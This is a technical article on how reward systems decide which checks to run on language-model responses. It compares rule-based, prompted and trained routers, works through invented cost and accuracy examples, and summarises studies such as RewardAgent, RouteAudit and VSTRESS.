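# Choosing which checks a reward model runs: rules, prompted routers and trained routers

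## What a verification router decides

A reward model scores a language model's responses or picks the better of two. Developers use the scores to train the language model (called the policy model in this role) to produce higher-scoring responses, and to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, which is called best-of-n. Some reward systems add *checks* to the general score. A check tests one aspect of a response, such as whether its facts are right, whether it keeps to a length limit or whether its code runs. Running every check on every response costs money, and checks make mistakes, so a system with several checks needs a component, the *router*, to decide which ones to run on a given input. The checks available to the router form its *catalogue*.

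*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward system of this kind, called RewardAgent. The paper illustrates it with the prompt "Write a bio of Qomolangma within 100 words" (Qomolangma is the Tibetan name for Mount Everest). Answer A has 132 words and gets the mountain's height wrong, while answer B has 96 words and gets it right. B is better, but an ordinary reward model may prefer A for its style and length.

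### What a general score misses

Reward models learn from preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or an automated process has labelled better. In the standard setup, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, the model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability that the first response is the preferred one:

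$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

Preference labels record which response was better but not why, so any feature that tends to accompany the preferred response, such as length, can end up driving the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. Annotators also often miss factual errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in one of two long answers and asked three annotators which answer was better. When the annotators chose a side,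 they agreed with the correct label only about 77% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels would penalise a factual error, such as a wrong height, only lightly.

Reward models can be biased against long answers as well as towards them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and the correct one padded to about 477 words. An unbiased model should rank the padded answer above the incorrect one as often as it ranks the short correct answer above the incorrect one. None of the five did. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised it and could rank a concise wrong answer above a longer right one. A newer model might well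 pick B on the Qomolangma prompt because B is shorter, regardless of the height or the 100-word limit, and B's shortness would count just as much in its favour if B gave the wrong height.

Reward models show the same weak spots on benchmarks. In RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The top model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 84.6% on factuality and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a given letter.

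*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of instruction-following. It has models rank about seven responses to the same instruction and measures agreement with human-verified rankings by Kendall correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none). No dedicated reward model scored above 0.2, and the Skywork model scored 0.133. General language models did better, especially when they judged one constraint at a time. GLM-4.6 scored 0.270 when it compared whole responses and 0.422 when it worked through a list of the constraints; Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513 and 0.572. People working through the same lists reached 0.755. These results are decent evidence for judging whether a response obeys the instruction separately from its general quality, although many of the benchmark's constraints concern style or situation, which a script can't check as easily as a word limit.

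### The formula

RewardAgent leaves the general score in place and adds the results of the checks to it:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. The base score $r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)$ comes from ArmoRM, a small ordinary reward model, and $\lambda$ is its weight. $A_x$ is the set of checks the router selects for the prompt. Each $a_i(x,y)$ is the score that check $i$ gives the response, and $w_i$ is the weight of that check. With two checks in the catalogue, one for facts and one for constraints, $A_x$ can contain neither, either one alone, or both. If it is empty, the score comes from ArmoRM alone.

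Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1 and left weights that vary with the prompt to future work. This makes the router more important than its place under the summation sign suggests, because its yes or no on each check is the only part of the formula's structure that adapts to the prompt.

### How the two checks work

Earlier fact-checking methods, such as FActScore, split a response into individual claims and look up every one, which is slow and expensive when a system must score many responses. RewardAgent's fact check covers only the points where two answers differ. A language model reads both answers and picks out the main contradiction between their claims, which for the Qomolangma bios is the height. It then writes a query to resolve the contradiction. The evidence comes from a search engine or from the model's own memory. Finally, the model reads the evidence alongside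 both answers and scores each for factual accuracy.

This saving means the check can miss errors that both responses share. If A and B gave the same wrong height, the check would find no contradiction there and would look nothing up. A's factuality score also depends on which answer it is compared with, although the notation $a_i(x,y)$ includes only one response.

The constraint check covers what Peng and colleagues call hard constraints, which a program can test objectively, such as length, format or forbidden words. A language model extracts the constraints from the prompt; the running example has one, "within 100 words". For each constraint, the model writes a short Python function that takes the response and returns true or false. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then runs the functions and averages the results. In the example, the function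 counts 132 words in A and 96 in B, so A scores 0 and B scores 1. A response that broke one of three constraints would score 2/3. The retry step only catches code that fails to run, so it would miss a function that runs but tests the wrong thing, such as a limit of 100 characters instead of 100 words.

The paper describes the factuality score as between 0 and 1, but the printed prompt uses a scale from 1 to 10, and the paper mentions no rescaling before the factuality and constraint scores are added. Because all the weights are 1, a factual error and a broken length limit count equally on the 0-to-1 scale, but on the 1-to-10 scale a one-point difference in factuality would cancel the whole constraint check. Anyone who copies the formula has to settle the scales before tuning the router.

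### Kinds of router, and what they see

Routers come in three kinds. A *rule-based trigger* is a fixed condition that switches a check on, such as the prompt containing "within" followed by a number and "words". A *prompted router* is a general language model that reads a description of each check and chooses among them, with no training for the task. RewardAgent uses one. A *trained router* is a model fitted to data on which checks or scorers succeed on which inputs.

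All of these designs also leave open what the router takes as input. In RewardAgent's formula, $A_x$ depends on the prompt alone. This saves compute because one decision serves every response to the prompt. Peng and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt in their best-of-n experiments, so a router that read responses would have had to process 32 texts for each prompt. Using the prompt alone also means that competing responses always face the same tests.

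The drawback is that the prompt gives only limited information about the responses. "Write a bio of Qomolangma within 100 words" states the length limit and implies that the bio will make factual claims, but the router would have to read the two bios to see whether they disagree about a fact. If A and B had given the same height and differed only in length, the fact check would have been wasted, and a router that sees only the prompt could not have detected this.

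The router built by Findeis and colleagues reads the responses. A language model answers questions about each one, such as whether the text might benefit from running code, and the system uses the answers to decide whether to run a fact check, a code check or a maths check. If none seems useful, it returns the verdict of an ordinary *judge*, a language model that assesses responses in writing. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) describes a verifier that follows a similar order for questions about images and video. It first parses the response for things like marked points and time segments, then decides which scoring functions to call.

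A router that reads responses one at a time may find a check useful for one answer and pointless for the other. When this happens, Findeis and colleagues choose at random, using the tools half the time and the ordinary judge otherwise. The problem would be worse in an additive formula like RewardAgent's, because a check run on only one answer would add points only to that answer.

### Missed checks and needless calls

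A router can fail to run a check that would have corrected the verdict (a *missed check*) or run one that does not improve it (a *needless call*). The table below works through the Qomolangma example with invented base scores of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, weights of 1, and both checks scored from 0 to 1.

| Checks run | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | A (wrong) |
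| Constraint check | 0.6 | 1.5 | B |
| Fact check, sound evidence | 0.6 | 1.5 | B |
| Both, sound evidence | 0.6 | 2.5 | B |
| Both, misleading evidence | 1.6 | 1.5 | A (wrong) |

With no checks, the longer answer wins and the router has missed a check. Either check alone would have been enough, because both faults are in the same answer. A router that runs only the fact check has therefore missed nothing, even though A breaks an explicit limit. If A had the right height and were only too long, skipping the constraint check would be a miss. Whether a check was missed depends on the base score and which other checks ran, so it can't be determined from the prompt alone.

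Some needless calls only waste money, such as running a code check on a biography. Running the fact check after the constraint check has put B ahead does the same, at least when only the winner matters, though this is much easier to see afterwards than beforehand.

The last row is the more troubling case. The constraint check has already put B in front, 1.5 to 0.6. Then the fact check runs, retrieves a page with an outdated height that happens to match A's figure, and awards its point to A. The wrong point cancels the right one and hands the decision back to the base score, which favoured A from the start. Poor evidence of this sort does seem to occur. When Peng and colleagues gave their fact check a search engine in place of the model's memory, the accuracy of one version on a set of knowledge questions fell from 68.2% to 60.7%, and they suspect noise in the search results. (A version with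 a weaker language model improved slightly, so search is not always the worse source.)

A needless check can do more harm when the verdict was already likely to be right without it. Suppose a check is right 90% of the time and completely overrides the Skywork model's general score. On RewardBench 2, it would raise accuracy on precise instructions from 66.3% to 90%, but lower accuracy on recognising on-topic answers from 98.4% to 90%. Real checks more often add to the score than override it, which makes both effects smaller but doesn't remove the asymmetry. Peng and colleagues cite the risk of accumulating errors, alongside cost, as a reason for selecting checks, and Findeis and colleagues fall back on the ordinary judge to limit the same risk. One has to measure the *headroom*, which is the possible gain from perfect selection over the best fixed set of checks.

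### Choosing a check, a reward model or a language model

Few researchers have directly studied how to choose checks. There is much more work on two related but distinct problems that are also called routing.

Choosing among reward models makes sense because none of them is best at everything. The Skywork model leads RewardBench 2 overall, but LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b beats it on factuality, 87.2% to 84.6%. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, trained a router to predict which reward model in a pool will pick the right answer, so that the system calls one model per pair of responses instead of all of them. An earlier method, LASER, gave its router only the prompt. Wu and Lu also include both responses because, they argue, a reward model's decision depends on what the responses contain and how they differ. *RLAR* (2026) has a language model make a similar choice using the prompt,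 the candidate responses and a description of each reward model. Averaging reward models' scores worked less well as more models were added, which seems similar to the problem of needless calls.

Still, a reward model returns a complete verdict, while a check covers only one aspect. In these systems, a router over reward models always picks exactly one. A router over checks may pick none or several, so it has to decide whether the input needs each check at all, a decision that doesn't arise when choosing a reward model.

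Choosing which language model answers a user happens even earlier. RouteLLM, for example, sends each query to either a strong or a weak model. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a router that predicts the average reward-model score each of five language models would earn for its responses to a prompt, and weighs that against computing cost. No response exists yet, so such a router can use only the prompt. A bad choice of model gives the user a worse answer or a larger bill, whereas a bad choice of check makes the reward model rank existing answers wrongly, and a policy model may then train on that ranking.

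The three problems differ most in their training data. To train a router over language models, developers can collect reward scores for each model's responses. To train one over reward models, Wu and Lu ran every candidate on labelled preference pairs and recorded whether it agreed with the label. To train a router over checks, developers need to compare the final verdict with and without each check, because the same fact check that lets B win with one base score is unnecessary with another.

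## Whether selecting checks beats a fixed set

A developer who runs the same checks on every input doesn't need to build or run a router. Selection is worthwhile only if different inputs benefit from different checks and the router can tell which inputs need which checks. Before building anything, a developer can measure the headroom to find out whether the inputs differ enough.

### Measuring the headroom

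The measurement needs a sample of preference pairs with reliable labels. The developer runs every check on every pair, saves the results, and uses them to work out the verdict each possible set of checks would have produced. A catalogue of $K$ checks has $2^K$ fixed sets, counting the empty one, so five checks give only 32 sets to compare.

Let $z_i(S)$ be 1 if the verdict on pair $i$ is right with the set of checks $S$, and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_i(S)$ be what those checks cost, and $\lambda$ the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to save one unit of cost. The net value of running $S$ on pair $i$ is then

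$$u_i(S) = z_i(S) - \lambda \, c_i(S)$$

The best fixed set has the highest average net value over the sample. Oracle selection uses the label to pick the most valuable set for each pair separately. The headroom is the difference:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_S u_i(S) \; - \; \max_S \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(S)$$

The two terms differ only in whether a set is chosen for each pair or once for the whole sample. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the headroom in accuracy alone. No router that picks from these sets can beat the best fixed set by more than $H$ on the same sample, provided the system combines check results the same way for both.

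### An accuracy example

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 pairs, the base score gets 700 right. Running a fact check on every pair corrects 100 wrong verdicts but makes 40 right ones wrong.

| Policy | Corrections kept | Errors let through | Pairs right | Gain over the base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run the check | 0 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Always run it | 100 | 40 | 760 | 6 points |
| Router | 80 | 10 | 770 | 7 points |
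| Oracle selection | 100 | 0 | 800 | 10 points |

Always running the check gains 6 of the 10 possible points, so routing can add at most 4. The router in the table is fairly good. It keeps four fifths of the corrections and blocks three quarters of the errors, but it gains only one point over always running the check.

With a single check, the headroom in accuracy is the smaller of the two counts, corrections or spoiled verdicts, divided by the number of pairs. If the check corrected 100 verdicts out of 1,000 pairs and spoiled only 5, it would be a better check, but its headroom would be only half a point, so the developer should run it every time. If it corrected 100 and spoiled 100, its average effect would be zero, but its headroom would be 10 points. A check's average effect is therefore a poor guide to whether routing it will improve accuracy.

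Only the 140 pairs on which the check changes the outcome matter for accuracy. Always running the check is right on 100 of them, or 71.4%, so a router has to beat that. The router in the table is right on 110, or 78.6%. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) proves a general version of this for routers that choose among models: the router wins exactly when its error rate, on the inputs where the choice matters, is below the headroom divided by the share of such inputs. Here that threshold is 4% / 14%, or 28.6%. Scores over all inputs can hide this, because a router whose choices are right or harmless on 96% of the 1,000 pairs only ties with always running the check.

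### A cost example

Routing can also pay by saving money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fact check costs \$0.02 and 30% of inputs need it, while a constraint check costs \$0.004 and 25% of inputs need it. The router itself costs \$0.0005 per input. For each check it has a recall of 90%, meaning it makes 90% of the needed calls, and a false-call rate of 10%, meaning it also runs the check on 10% of the inputs that don't need it. The expected cost per input is

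$$C = c_{\text{router}} + \sum_i c_i \left[ p_i R_i + (1-p_i) F_i \right]$$

where $c_i$ is the price of check $i$, $p_i$ the share of inputs that need it, $R_i$ the recall and $F_i$ the false-call rate. The router calls the fact check on $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 34\%$ of inputs and the constraint check on 30%. The total is $0.0005 + 0.0068 + 0.0012 = \$0.0085$, about a third of the \$0.024 that both checks cost on every input. In exchange, the router misses a needed fact check on 3% of inputs and a needed constraint check on 2.5%.

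| Policy | Cost per input | Missed checks per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | \$0 | 55 |
| Constraint check only | \$0.004 | 30 |
| Fact check only | \$0.02 | 25 |
| Both | \$0.024 | 0 |
| Router | \$0.0085 | 5.5 |

Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much a missed check costs the developer. Compared with running both checks, the router saves \$0.0155 per input and misses 0.055 checks, so it comes out ahead if a miss costs less than about \$0.28. Compared with the constraint check alone, the router costs \$0.0045 more and avoids 0.245 misses, so it comes out ahead if a miss costs more than about \$0.018. Between those values routing is the best policy. Below them a cheaper fixed set wins, and above them it is better to run everything. (These sums ignore the verdicts that needless calls spoil, which would count more heavily against running both.)

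The saving also depends on what the router costs. It would disappear if the developer used a large language model as the router and paid \$0.016 per decision.

### How much of the headroom a router can reach

Headroom measured on a sample can be partly luck. Many checks rely on a language model, whose output can change from one run to the next, and oracle selection counts every run that happened to come out right. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured this effect for trained models, not for checks. They trained five copies of one vision-language model, changing only the random seed, and drew 16 answers from each copy on 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy got it right at least 10% of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem appeared to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. They then shuffled the answers to each problem among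 the five copies to remove any real specialization, and the gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they picked copies using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap shrank to 2.0 points.

The same remedy should work for checks. The developer runs each model-based check twice, using the first run to make the oracle's choices and the second to score them. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero is not a substitute, because the output can still vary. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on the same 294 questions at temperature zero, and 5.4% of the scores changed. A plain word count doesn't vary between runs, though it could if a model writes new counting code each time.

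If the developer picks the best fixed set on the same sample that measures the headroom, an ordinary confidence interval will be too narrow. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, derive intervals that allow for this. On one benchmark of science questions, oracle selection among eight small language models beat the best single model by 9.7 points. The ordinary interval for that gain was 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected one was 1.6 to 18.1. Choosing the fixed set on separate data is simpler. In the accuracy example, a developer who had already chosen to always run the fact check could treat the 40 spoiled verdicts as a simple proportion of 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.9 to 5.4 points.

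A router may not be able to capture real headroom, because it has to infer the right choice from the prompt and perhaps the responses, while the oracle uses the label. Across four benchmarks, Shihab and colleagues found that oracle selection among their eight models beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the strongest prompt-based router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. At that rate, the 4 points of headroom in the accuracy example would yield 0.3 to 0.6 points, less than the one point I assumed for the router above.

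Other work on routing between models is similarly discouraging. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that most reach similar accuracy, far below the oracle. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), several recent routers, including commercial ones, fail to reliably beat a simple baseline. *VidRouteBench* (2026) mainly studies routing for video generation, but it also analyses the twelve closed models in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and finds almost no predictable specialisation among them.

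A router over checks has one advantage over these systems, because the responses already exist when it chooses. *The Routing Plateau* suggests that routers may need evidence from attempted answers, which its own routers lacked, to get closer to the oracle.

### RouteAudit: a test on verifiers

*ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of routing between verifiers. It compared trained routers with every fixed set of verifiers in a small catalogue, and tested them on 1,319 school maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For each problem, the system had to choose between an answer from a small model and one from a larger model. The small model was either Qwen3.5-0.8B, which got 45.1% of the problems right, or Qwen3.5-2B, which got 64.5%. The larger model, Qwen3-4B, got 89.3%.

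The catalogue held up to three verifiers:

- The small model's self-check asks the small model whether its own answer is right.
- The agreement check tests whether the two answers match and asks Qwen3-4B to judge between them.
- The larger model's self-check asks Qwen3-4B whether its own answer is right.

A small neural network chose an answer from the results of the verifiers that had run. Hu and colleagues used the same network for the fixed sets, the routers and the oracle, so that differences between them could only come from the choice of verifiers. They repeated the study in four settings, combining each of the two small models with a catalogue of either all three verifiers or only two (without the larger model's self-check).

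Net value was correctness minus a penalty for the calls. At the main penalty setting, running the full catalogue subtracted 0.1, equivalent to ten points of accuracy, and running part of it subtracted proportionally less. A right answer after one call out of two therefore scored 0.95.

| Small model and catalogue | Accuracy, all verifiers | Accuracy, agreement check alone | Net value, best fixed set | Net value, best trained router |
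|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, two verifiers | 89.84% | 89.84% | 0.8484 | 0.8484 |
| 2B, three verifiers | 89.78% | 89.78% | 0.8645 | 0.8636 |
| 0.8B, two verifiers | 89.69% | 89.69% | 0.8469 | 0.8469 |
| 0.8B, three verifiers | 89.69% | 89.69% | 0.8636 | 0.8620 |

The agreement check alone was as accurate as the full catalogue in every setting, with 50% fewer calls when there were two verifiers and 66.7% fewer when there were three. But a developer has to pick the verifier before seeing the test results. When the researchers picked it using separate calibration data, their choice matched the full catalogue in three of the four settings. In the fourth, a tie-break on speed chose the larger model's self-check, which was 0.4 points less accurate. A router that halves calls without losing accuracy improves on running every check, but here a fixed choice of one verifier did the same.

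Hu and colleagues trained 480 routers from six families, ranging from linear models to reinforcement learning. At the main price, no family beat the best fixed set in any setting. The table shows the best router of the six families for each setting. In the two-verifier settings, that router tied with the best fixed set by learning to call the agreement check on every problem, which in effect made it a fixed set.

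Some older routers from the same project did worse, losing 3.8 to 17.1 points of accuracy compared with running both verifiers. The largest loss came mainly from relying on the small model's self-check too early. Those runs also combined the verifier results by different rules. Rescoring one three-verifier router with the shared network brought it to within 0.4 points of the full catalogue, so part of what looked like bad routing came from how the results were combined.

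### How far the negative result goes

These results are good evidence against routing in this catalogue at this price, but much weaker evidence against routing in general. One reason is that no way of selecting verifiers could have gained much here. Always taking Qwen3-4B's answer would have been right 89.3% of the time, and the full catalogue raised that to between 89.7% and 89.8%, or about five to seven more problems out of 1,319.

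The study also had limited power to detect a gain. With this many problems and hundreds of simultaneous comparisons, the statistical test would have detected a true gain of one point only 2.7% of the time and one of three points 44% of the time. A developer who compares one router with one fixed set faces a less strict test. Among the sets that run at least one verifier, the best estimates of the headroom were 1.1 to 1.7 points, but the upper bounds on the oracle's full advantage were 3.4 to 4.5 points. Hu and colleagues did not verify how reliable those bounds are. The study can't exclude a gain of two or three points, which would matter to most developers.

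Because the price also matters, the researchers repeated the comparison at 16 other prices in each setting, including zero. In 45 of these 64 combinations, the bounds put the oracle's advantage above one point and the trained routers' gain at one point or less. The trained routers therefore missed gains that selection made possible, though no router could have achieved all of them, because an oracle can skip checks on problems that it will get wrong anyway.

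Two features of the design also make GSM8K an unfavourable test for a router. First, the system had to call at least one verifier or give no answer, whereas a reward model can return its base score when no check seems useful. Second, every input was the same kind of problem. In Lee's study of routing between models, a fixed table that assigned one model to each task type improved the results on 21 of the 29 questions where routing could help, although Lee fitted and scored the table on the same questions. Choosing by task type can't help on a benchmark with only one type, but it might well help a reward model that scores biographies, code and casual chat.

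### Checks that fail together

The verifiers in RouteAudit also tended to be wrong on the same problems. With the 2B model, the small model's self-check was wrong on 36.9% of problems and the agreement check on 28.1%. Both were wrong on 26.0%, compared with about 10% if their errors were unrelated, so using the self-check instead could have corrected the agreement check on only about 2% of all problems. Correlations between the errors of the small model's self-check and those of the other two verifiers ranged from 0.57 to 0.88, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Hu and colleagues did not measure the correlation between the other two, which both run on Qwen3-4B, or test a verifier that works differently, such as one that executes a program.

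The same group studied shared errors more directly in *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They simulated yes-or-no questions with five verdicts each, and each verdict was wrong about 36% of the time. When the errors were independent, a majority vote raised accuracy (averaged over the two kinds of question) from 64.2% to 75.2%. They then made four of the verdicts copy the fifth on a growing share of questions. The gain fell from 11.0 points to 6.0 when the four copied it half of the time, and to zero when they always copied it. Each verdict was about as accurate as before, but the copies added no information.

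A smaller part of the work used real verifiers. One call gave an accuracy of 71.9%, five calls to the same verifier gave 72.2%, and one call to each of five verifiers with less related errors gave 80.2%. These accuracy figures are more trustworthy than the paper's measures of dependence, which move in opposite directions. The overlap in errors falls from 0.78 for repeated calls to one model to 0.32 for calls to different model families, while a reported correlation rises from 0.21 to 0.69.

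*VSTRESS* also proposes a way to choose the next verifier. It values verifier $j$ by how much its verdict $V_j$ would reveal about the right answer $Y$, given the verdicts $V_S$ already in hand:

$$D(j \mid S) = I(Y; V_j \mid V_S)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the new verdict adds no information to the old ones. The method subtracts a margin for uncertainty, divides by the cost of the call, and stops when its confidence is high enough or no remaining call is worth its cost. With a budget of about 5,120 calls, it reached 65.4% accuracy at an average of 3.4 calls per item, compared with 63.8% for five calls on every item and 60.5% for one. This favours selection, but the comparison is less complete than the one in RouteAudit because the baselines are fixed numbers of calls, not every fixed set of verifiers.

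Using stronger models as judges doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on preference pairs, which is closer to what a reward model does. They summarise $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$ by an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judgements from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

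It is also hard to predict from a judge's design whether its errors will differ from another judge's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlations between models from the same developer, while Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges shared errors about as much across developers as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of judge and still finds correlated errors, with only small gains from passing cases from one kind to the other. A developer therefore has to measure the overlap on labelled data, which is easy to do with the results saved from the headroom measurement.

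A weak judge adds little to a panel, even if its errors differ from those of the other judges. Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six frontier ones, which doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different developers reached 93.3% without the small judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly finds that the best single judge can beat a panel whose members make the same mistakes.

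The checks in a system like RewardAgent are less alike than any of these judges. A word count fails when the code tests the wrong limit, and a fact check fails when the evidence is bad, so one failure gives little reason to expect the other. They are not fully independent, since a language model that misreads the prompt could upset both. The two checks also test different things. In RouteAudit, one verifier could replace the others because they all checked whether a maths answer was right, but a word count can't replace a fact check when two biographies differ only in the height they give for a mountain. This makes it more likely that different inputs need different checks, and that the headroom is larger than in RouteAudit. The oracle setting that Peng and colleagues report for RewardAgent comes closest to measuring this headroom.

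## Rules keyed to prompt type

The maths problems in RouteAudit were all of one kind. A reward model used in training usually scores many kinds of prompt, and the developer often knows in advance which kind each one is. The router can then be a set of rule-based triggers, one for each check. In the notation of RewardAgent's formula, check $i$ runs when its condition $g_i$ returns 1:

$$A_x = \{\, i : g_i(x, m_x) = 1 \,\}$$

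Here $m_x$ is any data the developer has stored with the prompt $x$. The conditions are ordinary code, so they take almost no compute, and the same prompt always gets the same checks.

### What a rule reads

The crudest condition is which dataset a prompt came from. Developers assemble training prompts from named datasets, and if every prompt in a dataset asks for working code, a rule can turn on the code check from the name alone. RewardAgent's oracle setting in effect uses such a rule, with checks selected by benchmark.

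A condition can also test for data stored with the prompt, such as a reference answer, a list of constraints or unit tests (short programs that try the code on known inputs). This is usually safer than relying on the dataset label, because the check often needs that data to run. For example, a check that runs unit tests can't be used on a prompt that is labeled "code" but has no unit tests.

If the developer has stored nothing about the prompt, the rule has to identify the prompt's type from its wording. A text pattern for word limits should cover "under" and "at most" as well as "within". Patterns for factual prompts are harder to write, because few phrases reliably signal that the answer will make factual claims.

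The table applies such rules to the running example and three other prompts.

| Prompt | What the rules find | Checks run |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a bio of Qomolangma within 100 words" | Dataset label "biographies"; "within", a number and "words" in the text | Fact check and constraint check |
| "What is 15% of 240?" | Stored reference answer, 36 | Comparison with the reference |
| "Write a Python function that reverses a string" | Stored unit tests | Code check |
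| "How can I calm down before an interview?" | Nothing | None; the base score stands |

The conditions are independent, so the first prompt can meet two of them. Many training recipes use a simpler design, a lookup that maps each label to exactly one verifier. Such a lookup would have to send the Qomolangma prompt to either the fact check or the constraint check.

### Verifiers assigned by category

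Rules keyed to prompt type suit reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where an automatic test, not a reward model, supplies the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, pairs maths with symbolic verification, code with unit tests, formal logic with proof checking, factual questions with a database lookup and games with the final result. The only failure it mentions is an incorrect response passing the test. Choosing the wrong test is another, and it can also give a correct response a low score.

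*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes using a different verifier for each domain. On maths prompts, a program puts the final answer into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. On code prompts, the system runs the generated code on test cases. The training prompts are grouped by domain and source dataset, so each prompt has a domain label before training starts. At Meta, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues had already proposed the general idea in *The Perfect Blend* (2024), which describes a "mixture of judges" for training one model on many tasks.

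Work on tool use gives a more detailed account of such a rule. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, generate practice tasks in which a model has to call a software tool, such as a function that returns a share price. Their pipeline, COVERT, starts from a simple task with a known correct call and final answer, then makes it harder in one of six ways. It also attaches a tag $m_k$, which records the capability that the task tests and the type of verifier to use. The reward for correctness depends on the tag:

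$$r_{\text{cor}}(\tau, m_k) = \begin{cases} \text{match}(\tau, c^*, a^*) & \text{if } m_k = \text{exact} \\ \text{judge}(\tau, c^*, k) & \text{if } m_k = \text{judge-assisted} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the model's whole attempt, $c^*$ the correct call, $a^*$ the correct final answer and $k$ the capability label. Both verifiers return 0 or 1. A separate check on the format of the tool call runs on every task, regardless of the rule.

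Four of the six changes (adding distracting tools, rewording the query, changing the format of the tool's output and surrounding that output with noise) leave the correct call and answer intact, so exact matching works for them. The other two, a faulty tool output and a problematic query, such as one that leaves out a required detail, change what a good response looks like. For example, if the tool returns "Connection error" instead of Tesla's share price, a good response reports the failure, but exact matching would still require the original price. The rule sends these cases to a small language model, which receives the capability label and decides whether the response shows that one behaviour.

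COVERT's labels should be unusually reliable, because the program that introduces the difficulty also writes the label. The judge's reliability is less certain, since Xu and colleagues did not systematically compare its verdicts with human ones. Training on these rewards raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 56.5% to 59.9% on one tool-use benchmark and from 53.0% to 59.3% on another. But the experiments compare COVERT with other ways of training the model and don't test its rule against a single verifier for every task, so we can't tell how much choosing the verifier by rule contributed to the gains.

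These recipes are a loose precedent for a system like RewardAgent, because they choose which verifier supplies the reward for correctness. That is closer to choosing a reward model than to adding checks to a general score. A wrong choice also does more harm, because there is no base score to offset the error.

### Argos: a model with a rule table in its prompt

Argos, the Microsoft verifier described in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, is a prompted router, though it can look rule-based because its choices largely follow the format of the expected answer. After the parsing step, a multimodal language model reads the question, the response, the reference answer and the images or video. Its prompt describes six scoring functions, and it returns an ordered list of the ones to run.

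The prompt nevertheless contains what amounts to a rule table. By default, the model should pick one function that tests whether the points marked in the response fall on the right objects (there are separate versions for natural images and for charts or diagrams), then exactly one test of the answer:

| Expected answer | Test |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, multiple choice, or an exact count | Exact match with the reference |
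| A measurement or other continuous number | Within 5% of the reference |
| Open text | Same meaning as the reference, according to a language model |

The sixth function, which rates the reasoning, is optional. In the paper's main text, Argos tests points only when the response marks some, but the printed prompt calls for this test in almost all cases. Anyone copying the design has to choose between these two rules.

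The choice of answer test matters most, because the other scores count only if the answer passes. With the weights in the paper, a wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores

$$R = \frac{1 + R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{reasoning}}}{2.1}$$

when all three kinds of score are in use. $R_{\text{spatial}}$ is the share of marked points that are correct, and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ measures how well the reasoning supports the answer. Suppose a picture shows 40 people and the response counts 41. Exact match gives 0, but the 5% tolerance would let the answer through and could earn it nearly full marks.

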